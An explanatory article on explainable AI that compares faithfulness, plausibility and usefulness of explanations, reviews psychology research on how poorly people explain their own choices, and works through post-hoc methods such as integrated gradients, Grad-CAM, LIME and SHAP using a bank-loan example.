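# Explainable AI and human-like reasoning: can people inspect and trust explanations of neural networks?

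## What is an explanation of a neural network, and when is it like human reasoning?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of the work concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and some credit-scoring systems. Engineers don't write a neural network's rules by hand. They set up a training procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that people design the learning process but don't specify what the model learns. The survey's term for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it is the "interpretability gap". Beisbart notes in *Epistemology of Artificial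 Intelligence* (2026) that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system gave a certain output for a given input.

### A network, a language model and a refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses a network to screen loan applications. An applicant's file enters the network as a row of numbers: income, debts, years in the present job, missed payments, a code for the neighbourhood. The network consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces any negative sum with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

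a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result, a, is the unit's *activation*. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs and repeats the operation with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, such as an estimated 31 per cent chance of default. The bank refuses every applicant whose estimate is above 25 per cent. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's estimates with what past borrowers did and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one applicant to the next.

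If the bank gave a refused applicant every weight and activation, she would have a complete and exact record of the calculation. She could redo the arithmetic and get 31 per cent herself, but she still would not know why the bank turned her down. No single weight stands for "too much debt". The debt figure feeds many units, and its effect depends on her other figures, because the fixed function turns off some units for one applicant and leaves them active for another. From the printout alone, she could hardly tell whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or whether the neighbourhood code had acted as a proxy for her ethnicity. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) grant that such a printout comes from the decision process itself, but conclude that for all but the most trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to use.

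A *language model* is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. If the bank replaced its scoring network with a language model, the applicant's file might contain a paragraph that compares her debts with her income and ends in a refusal, much like a loan officer's memo. Since each word becomes part of the input for the words after it, this written reasoning can influence the decision. But the network still uses weights and activations to compute each word, and none of that computation appears in the written reasoning.

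### What an explanation can be, and what it can be good for

Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "We refused the loan because your debts are high for your income." The type of explanation depends first on where this sentence came from. If a neural network made the decision, a second program may have taken the file and the verdict and written a suitable sentence. The sentence is then a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate step produces after the decision and that may or may not match how the network made it. The bank may instead use a score sheet with two points for debts above 40 per cent of income and one for each missed payment, and refuse the loan at three points. This is *transparent reasoning*, because the applicant can read the steps that produce the verdict.

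*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. If the network's estimate depended on the neighbourhood code and would have been the same with half the debt, the sentence about debts is unfaithful. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. The sentence about debts may still be entirely plausible, since lenders do care about debt. *Usefulness* is the degree to which an explanation helps a person with a task. The same sentence can help a reviewer at the bank catch mistaken refusals but mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again.

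*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about systems that process language, did much to popularize the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers often conflated the two, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. Such explanations are easy to produce. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to write what people find acceptable, but nothing in that training makes its explanations match how the model it describes reaches its decisions.

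Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply to the bank. The first is that asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each decision, but instead highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation, and they would perform better even though every highlight was false. The example is artificial, but the same reasoning applies to any explanation that merely happens to look better when the model is right.

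Jacovi and Goldberg are equally suspicious of systems labelled "inherently interpretable", which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to explanations after the fact. They think someone has to verify that label. The bank's score sheet passes easily, but a network with one readable component might not if its decision depends mostly on the rest of the network. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. It should be faithful enough for its purpose on the kinds of input that matter.

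How closely an explanation must match the actual decision process depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath point out that countless explanations can fit a given decision, but only one matches the process behind it, and the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. If a service robot takes a surprising route down a corridor, they accept any explanation that the user will understand and that fits the robot's behaviour. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the true reason. An applicant who suspects discrimination also needs the true reason.

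### Three things that "human-like" can mean

Explanations of networks attract the word "human-like", and people who use it may have quite different properties in mind.

"Human-like" may describe the form of an explanation. "Because your debts are high for your income" resembles a reason a person would give, because it cites a consideration that a loan officer would recognise and links it to the decision. This resemblance depends only on the text. It makes the explanation more plausible, but the explanation can have any degree of faithfulness, including none.

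"Human-like" may describe the network's process. For example, a network that assesses loan applications might compare an applicant with similar earlier borrowers, as an experienced lender might, or work from evidence to conclusion in steps like those of a person thinking. This is an empirical claim about what happens inside the network, and supporting it also requires evidence about how people think. The claim could be true even if the network gave no explanation, since a network could compute exactly as a loan officer thinks and output only "31 per cent".

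"Human-like" can also describe what a person can do with an explanation. When a colleague gives reasons, people can question a doubtful step, correct a wrong fact, infer what the colleague would say about the next case, and decide when to overrule the colleague. An explanation that supports all of these uses is human-like in use, whatever its form and whatever the process behind it. The score sheet does well by this measure, even though people don't reason by adding up points.

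Whether explanations of neural networks are like human reasoning depends on whether we mean likeness in form, process or use. They can be alike in form, as chatbots show, but that leaves most of the question open. Likeness in process has to be investigated separately for each network. Likeness in use matters most to someone who must inspect a decision and answer for it, and establishing it requires both faithful explanations and trials with people. Human explanations are also an imperfect standard, since much of what goes into a human decision is not conscious thought and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

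### From MYCIN to human-like intelligence

Researchers worked on explanation well before neural networks came into general use. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, was a program that advised doctors on serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules supplied by medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe its explanations in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the infection had also begun outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the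 grounds for a statement, which were sometimes the doctor's own answer to an earlier question.

The system's reasoning was transparent because it displayed the same rules it used to generate its advice. Its designers did not claim that it reasoned like a person. Scott and colleagues wrote that a consultation system need not imitate human reasoning, but had to use much the same knowledge as an expert and reach much the same answers.

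The limits of the method became clear when the rules were used to teach medical students. One rule says, in effect, not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, lists the reasons it leaves out. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which most people would want to avoid. MYCIN could report only that it had followed the rule. A doctor with a gravely ill child and no good alternative would need the missing reasons to judge whether to prescribe the drug despite the staining. MYCIN explained the order of its questions no better. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often considered one possibility before another only because people had typed the rules in that order.

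Physicians had this gap as well as the program. When the researchers asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had evidently not consciously taken those steps when using the rules. Clancey concluded that experts' rules leave out steps that ordinary cases never require. He also found that a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited that explanation, but it still helped students remember the rule.

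MYCIN's explanations thus show that an explanation can be almost completely faithful without giving a reason. A doctor can see from a faithful trace which rule the program applied, but whether the rule is a good one is a separate medical question. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) regretted having labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought it would have been more accurate to call them "our representations" of what three named doctors knew. He had also come to doubt that a rule has one objective justification, since people can give any number of rationales for or against it as circumstances change.

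Unlike earlier rule-based systems, neural networks had no written rules to display. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), it aimed to help end users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2017 set of slides by the programme's manager, Gunning, lists questions a user should be able to ask: "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?", "How do I correct an error?" People ask colleagues such questions, so the programme sought explanations that people could use as they use human ones. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe systems that users can "appropriately" trust, a goal that an explanation would not meet if it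 raised trust in good and bad decisions alike. Besides new models and interfaces, the programme funded work on the psychology of explanation and trials in data analysis and autonomous systems, according to the toolkit site XAITK.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) complain that many supposed explanations leave users to do the explaining. They describe an opaque system as one that gives only an output. An interpretable system lets users study how inputs map mathematically to outputs, as in a simple regression, where they can see the weight given to a variable such as debt. A comprehensible system gives words or pictures with its output, which users must piece together into their own explanation. They suggest that doctors act like comprehensible systems with patients, mentioning a few telling results, and like interpretable systems with other doctors,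 who can follow the technical argument.

Both have the same problem, which is that people with different background knowledge will piece together different stories. If the bank's network printed "debt, neighbourhood, job tenure" beside its refusal, the applicant might blame her debts while a regulator suspected discrimination. Doran and colleagues therefore call a system "truly explainable" only if it does the reasoning itself. They sketch an engine that takes the words a network outputs, looks them up in a store of facts about how the things they name are related, and builds an argument for the output. In principle, such a store could hold what the tetracycline rule lacked. But the engine works from the network's output, so it could give a valid argument for refusing the loan even if the network reached that decision another way. Their position paper includes a diagram of the proposal but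 reports no working system.

Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Advancing Explainable AI Toward Human-Like Intelligence*, argue that the usual methods, which mark the influential parts of an input, indicate where a decision came from but not how or why it was made. They think explanations should work more like human thought, which uses reasoning, association, similarity and analogy. They favour methods that compare a new case as a whole with typical earlier ones. A bank, for example, would show a loan applicant the past borrowers she most resembles. Beyond explanations that people can use, the paper sets a much larger goal of "human-like intelligence", by which it means machines with cognitive and emotional capacities resembling those of people, and it includes self-awareness among the matters to explore. It does not show that building such machines would make their decisions easier to explain, and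 a network that worked like a brain might be as hard to understand as a brain.

Zhou and Jiang survey other people's work and report no experiment on whether human-like explanations are more faithful or help anyone. Their only quantitative comparison is a table of image classifiers tested on a standard set of photographs. A system that reasons from typical examples scores 94.31 per cent, against 90.32 for VGG-16, a well-known conventional network. This suggests that readability need not reduce accuracy on a task of that size. The table's interpretability ratings are much weaker evidence. Zhou and Jiang rate one network with 132.6 million parameters "high" and VGG-16, with 138 million, "very low", but give no measurement to support either rating.

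*XAI2Brain* (2026), a reworked version from the same centre at Lancaster University, makes more cautious claims. It describes the comparison as purely illustrative and the ratings as qualitative, presents no new data, and denies that artificial and biological representations are equivalent. It now treats human-like intelligence as a "design aspiration" for systems that suit people better, rather than a literal reproduction of human thought. It also acknowledges that explanations built around human ways of thinking still have limited empirical validation across different fields and groups of users.

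## How well do people explain their own reasoning?

If explanations of neural networks are meant to resemble human ones, it matters how good the human ones are. Psychologists have tested this by influencing people's choices in known ways and then asking them why they chose as they did. People answer fluently but are often wrong about their reasons.

### Stockings, job applicants and photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, possibly because shoppers tend to wait until they have seen everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had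 mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked to explain a decision, they judge what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than recalling how they made it. Someone asked why they liked a stocking might therefore mention its weave but not its place on a table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and reported how facts in the file had affected their ratings. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect a reader. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. For ratings of intelligence, both also matched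 the facts' real effects (0.94 for readers, 0.98 for outsiders). For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had little relation to the real effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Nisbett and Wilson argued that readers were right about intelligence because everyone in their culture knows what counts as a sign of it. They concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

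The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics objected that the article never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own thinking. Each correlation in that experiment compares averages for only five facts, too few for a correlation near zero to show that people know nothing.

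The stocking study measured the effect of position on the whole group, so it also cannot identify any particular shopper whose reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. The total rises to no more than 26 per cent if it includes every swap they identified, or might have identified, in interviews afterwards.

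In the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, so those features cannot have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked. One participant, looking at a photo of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

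Johansson and colleagues called this effect *choice blindness*. The choices had little consequence for the participants, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if told to look for them. The experiment also does not show that people's reasons for their real choices were false. But a listener could not have told from the way people explained a choice whether they had actually made it.

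### The feeling of being able to explain

People also overestimate how well they can explain things outside their own minds. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, worked. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. The researchers called the initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's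 ratings of their understanding of unrelated things.

The illusion may have several sources. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that ambiguous rating instructions may explain some of the overconfidence. People may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks how it works but wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

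Even a modest illusion of understanding matters for explanations of networks, because the person receiving the explanation can have it too. A loan officer may feel that she understands the bank's network after reading a short account of it, and discover her mistake only when she has to predict its next decision.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that many inaccurate reports result from asking for the wrong thing at the wrong time. They assumed that short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, but has room for perhaps four items and loses them as new ones arrive. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head at various moments holds the 3 she carries and the intermediate product 315. If she talks as she works, she can say these numbers. If someone asks her much later how she did it, she has to retrieve whatever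 reached long-term memory, and may fill the gaps with general knowledge of how people multiply. She can never say how she got from 3 + 4 to 7, because she recalls that answer in one step.

Asking people for their reasons during a task can change how they do it, because people often don't attend to their reasons while acting and have to work them out when asked. Thinking aloud may slow them slightly but, according to Ericsson and Simon, doesn't change the course of their thinking.

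Ericsson and Simon applied this distinction to a 1931 experiment by Maier that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. Ericsson and Simon pointed to a less noticed result. People who described the solution as arriving in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. When people recognize a solution suddenly, they may have nothing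 in memory to report about how they reached it.

Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what passes through a person's attention, while Nisbett and Wilson doubted reports of what caused a response, so the two articles conflict less than they seem to. A shopper thinking aloud might say that one pair of stockings felt smoother. That could be an accurate report of her thought even if the position of the stockings had caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is about. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall with delay, and allowed that people interrupted in the middle of a thought might report it correctly. Thinking aloud still leaves things out, because people tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, and long practice removes intermediate steps that they could have reported.

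Timing matters for language models too. A chain of thought comes before the answer, while a *self-explanation*, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer, usually comes after it. Timing alone doesn't make either one faithful.

### What people want from an explanation

A complete and accurate record of someone's thinking would often be a poor explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and drew four findings. Explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. They are selective, picking one or two causes out of very many. They refer to causes, which people find more satisfying than probabilities. They are also social, because the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

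The bank's score sheet, with its limit of three points, can show why completeness is a fault in an explanation. Suppose an applicant scores two points for debts at 45 per cent of her income and one for a missed payment. Her brother has the same debts but no missed payments, so he scores two and gets his loan. She asks why the bank refused her and not him. A full causal account would include her debts, the missed payment, the strike that caused it, the threshold and the meeting at which managers set it. All of this might be true, but most of it applies equally to her brother, so the useful answer is that she missed a payment.

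If she compares herself with a neighbour who has also missed one payment but whose debts are only 30 per cent of income, the answer changes to her debts. Both answers are faithful because in each case the cited difference accounts for the different outcomes. Telling her that the bank refuses 70 per cent of people with her score would not explain either difference in outcome. *Explainable AI* (2017), citing the philosopher Lipton, notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because it requires understanding only what differs between the two cases. In Miller's example, most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang.

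These findings describe the explanations people ask for and accept, which may not be true. A shopper who says that the right-hand stockings have a finer weave than the others gives a false explanation that still meets all four of Miller's conditions: it is contrastive, cites a single cause, avoids statistics and suits the interviewer's question. Selecting causes also lets a speaker mislead. For example, a loan officer can mention only the most respectable of several real causes.

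In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reach most judgements by intuitive processes they cannot observe, and that the ability to give reasons evolved to help people justify their actions to others and persuade them. This would explain why people produce reasons so easily, and why they accept weak support for their own side but judge other people's arguments more carefully.

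In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. They had people argue for their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong. The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test. But if people judge arguments better than they produce them, a stated reason may be valuable mainly because someone else can challenge it.

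### Are machines held to a higher standard?

People know so little about their own decisions that it can seem unfair to demand more of machines, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decisions are opaque and suggest that people overestimate how transparent a human decision-maker can be. When a judge or an official has to justify a decision, we expect reasons based on beliefs and aims, not an account of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should be given at the same level, and that some proposals for regulation ask for more than is necessary or helpful.

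Human self-knowledge is a poor benchmark for machine explanations. Whether we should therefore accept the same kind of reasons from machines as from people depends on what else makes people's reasons acceptable, since people rarely trust a colleague because of her explanations alone.

Much of our trust in people's explanations comes from shared background. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, describes the *common ground* of a human team, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let its members predict one another's actions. When a loan officer says that an applicant's debts were too high, her manager can assume that she knows what debt is, that she would allow for an obvious typing error and that she ignored the applicant's handwriting. If a neural network's output came with the same explanation, the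 manager could not assume any of these things about the network until someone had tested them.

The loan officer is also accountable. She can lose her job for refusing loans on bad grounds, and she is expected to apply her stated reasons consistently. If she refuses one applicant over a missed payment, she will have to explain why she approved another who missed two. A network can't be penalized, so the bank has to answer for the network's decisions, which it can hardly do without finding out how the network makes them.

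A neural network may have a longer track record than a person. A bank can test a network on thousands of past loan applications before using it, which provides far more evidence than the bank has about a newly hired loan officer. A good record can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain, as long as new applicants resemble the earlier ones. It doesn't show that the system is fair, since a network could predict defaults well while using the neighbourhood code as a proxy for ethnicity.

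Questioning people about their reasoning works best when there is something to check their answers against. A participant in the photograph experiment, pressed for more detail, might well have given more reasons for preferring the face he had rejected, but the photograph he first pointed to would have exposed the mistake. An investigator checking a loan officer's explanation has to rely on documents and the officer's other decisions, because the officer would remember the application if she were given it again. The bank's network does not retain the first submission, so the bank can resubmit the file with only the neighbourhood code changed and see whether the estimate changes.

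## How do methods applied after training explain a single decision?

Most post-hoc methods refine a simple experiment, such as changing only the neighbourhood code in a loan file and running the network again. The result is usually a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input for its share in the output. A *counterfactual explanation* instead states a change to the input that would have changed the output.

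### Gradients and heat maps

The simplest attribution uses the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for a network that had learned from 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. For images very close to a given photograph, the network's score S for a class such as "dog" is roughly linear:

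S ≈ w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ + b

Here Iᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the derivative ∂S/∂Iᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. A *saliency map* shows the size of each wᵢ, ignoring its sign, as a bright or dark point. One backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training, produces the whole map.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x is given no importance, although it is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. A loan network could behave the same way. If an applicant's debts are so high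 that the estimated risk has levelled off, another pound of debt doesn't change the estimate, and the gradient for debt is zero even though her application was rejected because of debt.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients on the way from a neutral starting point, the *baseline*, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, xᵢ is the actual value of feature i, x′ᵢ is its baseline value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes the result as cumulative sensitivity along that line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. With several features, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input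 and the output at the baseline. Using 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral closely enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as one would expect, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, a quirk the network had picked up from its training data.

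The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline for photographs, but a black pixel then gets an attribution of zero whatever its role in the prediction, because its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero. A loan file has no obvious neutral baseline. An average applicant, an applicant with no income and an applicant who just qualifies would all produce different attributions for the same refusal.

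Maps of single pixels are also grainy, and often look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore worked with activations deeper in the network. In a *convolutional network*, the usual kind for images at the time, each layer produces several grids of activations called feature maps, and each map responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that keeps the layout of the image:

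αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score for the class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation at position (i, j) in feature map k, and Z is the number of positions. The first line averages the effect of map k on the score. The second line weights each map by its average effect, adds the maps together and drops negative totals, leaving the regions that support the class. For two well-known networks, this gives a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges and lays over the photograph.

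Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It classified only 82 per cent of test images correctly, and the heat maps centred on faces and hairstyles. The heat maps showed only which parts of the images influenced the network, so the researchers also used its mistakes and a count of the training images to work out that gender was the problem. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the totals the same, a retrained network reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test.

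### LIME: a simple model around one decision

Gradient methods require access to the inside of the network. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", the software takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
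2. It makes many copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which patches are present, using at most K patches.

The fitting step chooses the linear model g that minimises

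Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original photograph, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction of that probability. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The weights of g are the explanation. For text, words take the place of patches.

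To test whether such explanations reveal a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations. For the misclassified husky, the explanation left the snowy background visible and greyed out the animal. After seeing the explanations, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

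The experiment shows that LIME can expose a shortcut that a few correct predictions would hide. But the case was favourable, because the flaw involved a single visible feature and the students had all taken a machine learning course. Also, nobody looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

LIME revealed a similar flaw in a classifier that nobody had sabotaged. The classifier distinguished internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

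LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the pieces of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. They also warn that LIME's linear model may fit the original model badly even close to the original input, though the software can measure and report how well it fits.

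### SHAP and a worked example

LIME's weights depend on settings such as σ, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice. They observed that LIME and five other methods all give explanations in the form of a base value plus one number for each feature, and proved that only one way of assigning the numbers meets three conditions. The base value and the numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features.

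The numbers that meet these conditions are *Shapley values*, which come from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide a joint gain among the members of a team. Lundberg and Lee named their method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those features are known. The last bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average amount that feature i adds, over every order in which the features could be revealed.

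Suppose that a small loan model has two features, income and credit history, and outputs a risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.60. For one applicant, the average output is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only her income, 0.40 with only her credit history, and 0.90 with both. If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and credit history then adds 0.40. If credit history comes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.50. With two features each order counts for half:

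Income: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35

Credit history: ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.25

The total is right, since 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.90. The bank could tell the applicant that her income contributed 0.35 to her risk score and her credit history 0.25.

Now suppose that the bank had used a purely additive model, in which each feature always adds the same amount.

| What the model has | Joint model | Additive model |
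|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Credit history only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Both features | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of credit history | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The attributions are identical, but the models combine her income and credit history differently. In the joint model, income alone adds 0.20 and credit history alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the two occur together, and the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between them. She needs both features to pass 0.60 in this model, whereas in the additive model her income is enough by itself. Nobody could recover this difference from the two scores, even though both are exactly correct.

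A loan officer might say, "We'd have overlooked the low income if her record had been good, but it wasn't." This is reasoning because it shows how one consideration affects another, which a list of weights can't do. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) make a similar point in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, using an example from Miller. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, she will assume that it lost one. If told that it has two, she may decide that it is a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight can describe how wings affect her judgment. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method addresses neither the interactions between features nor the logic a network uses.

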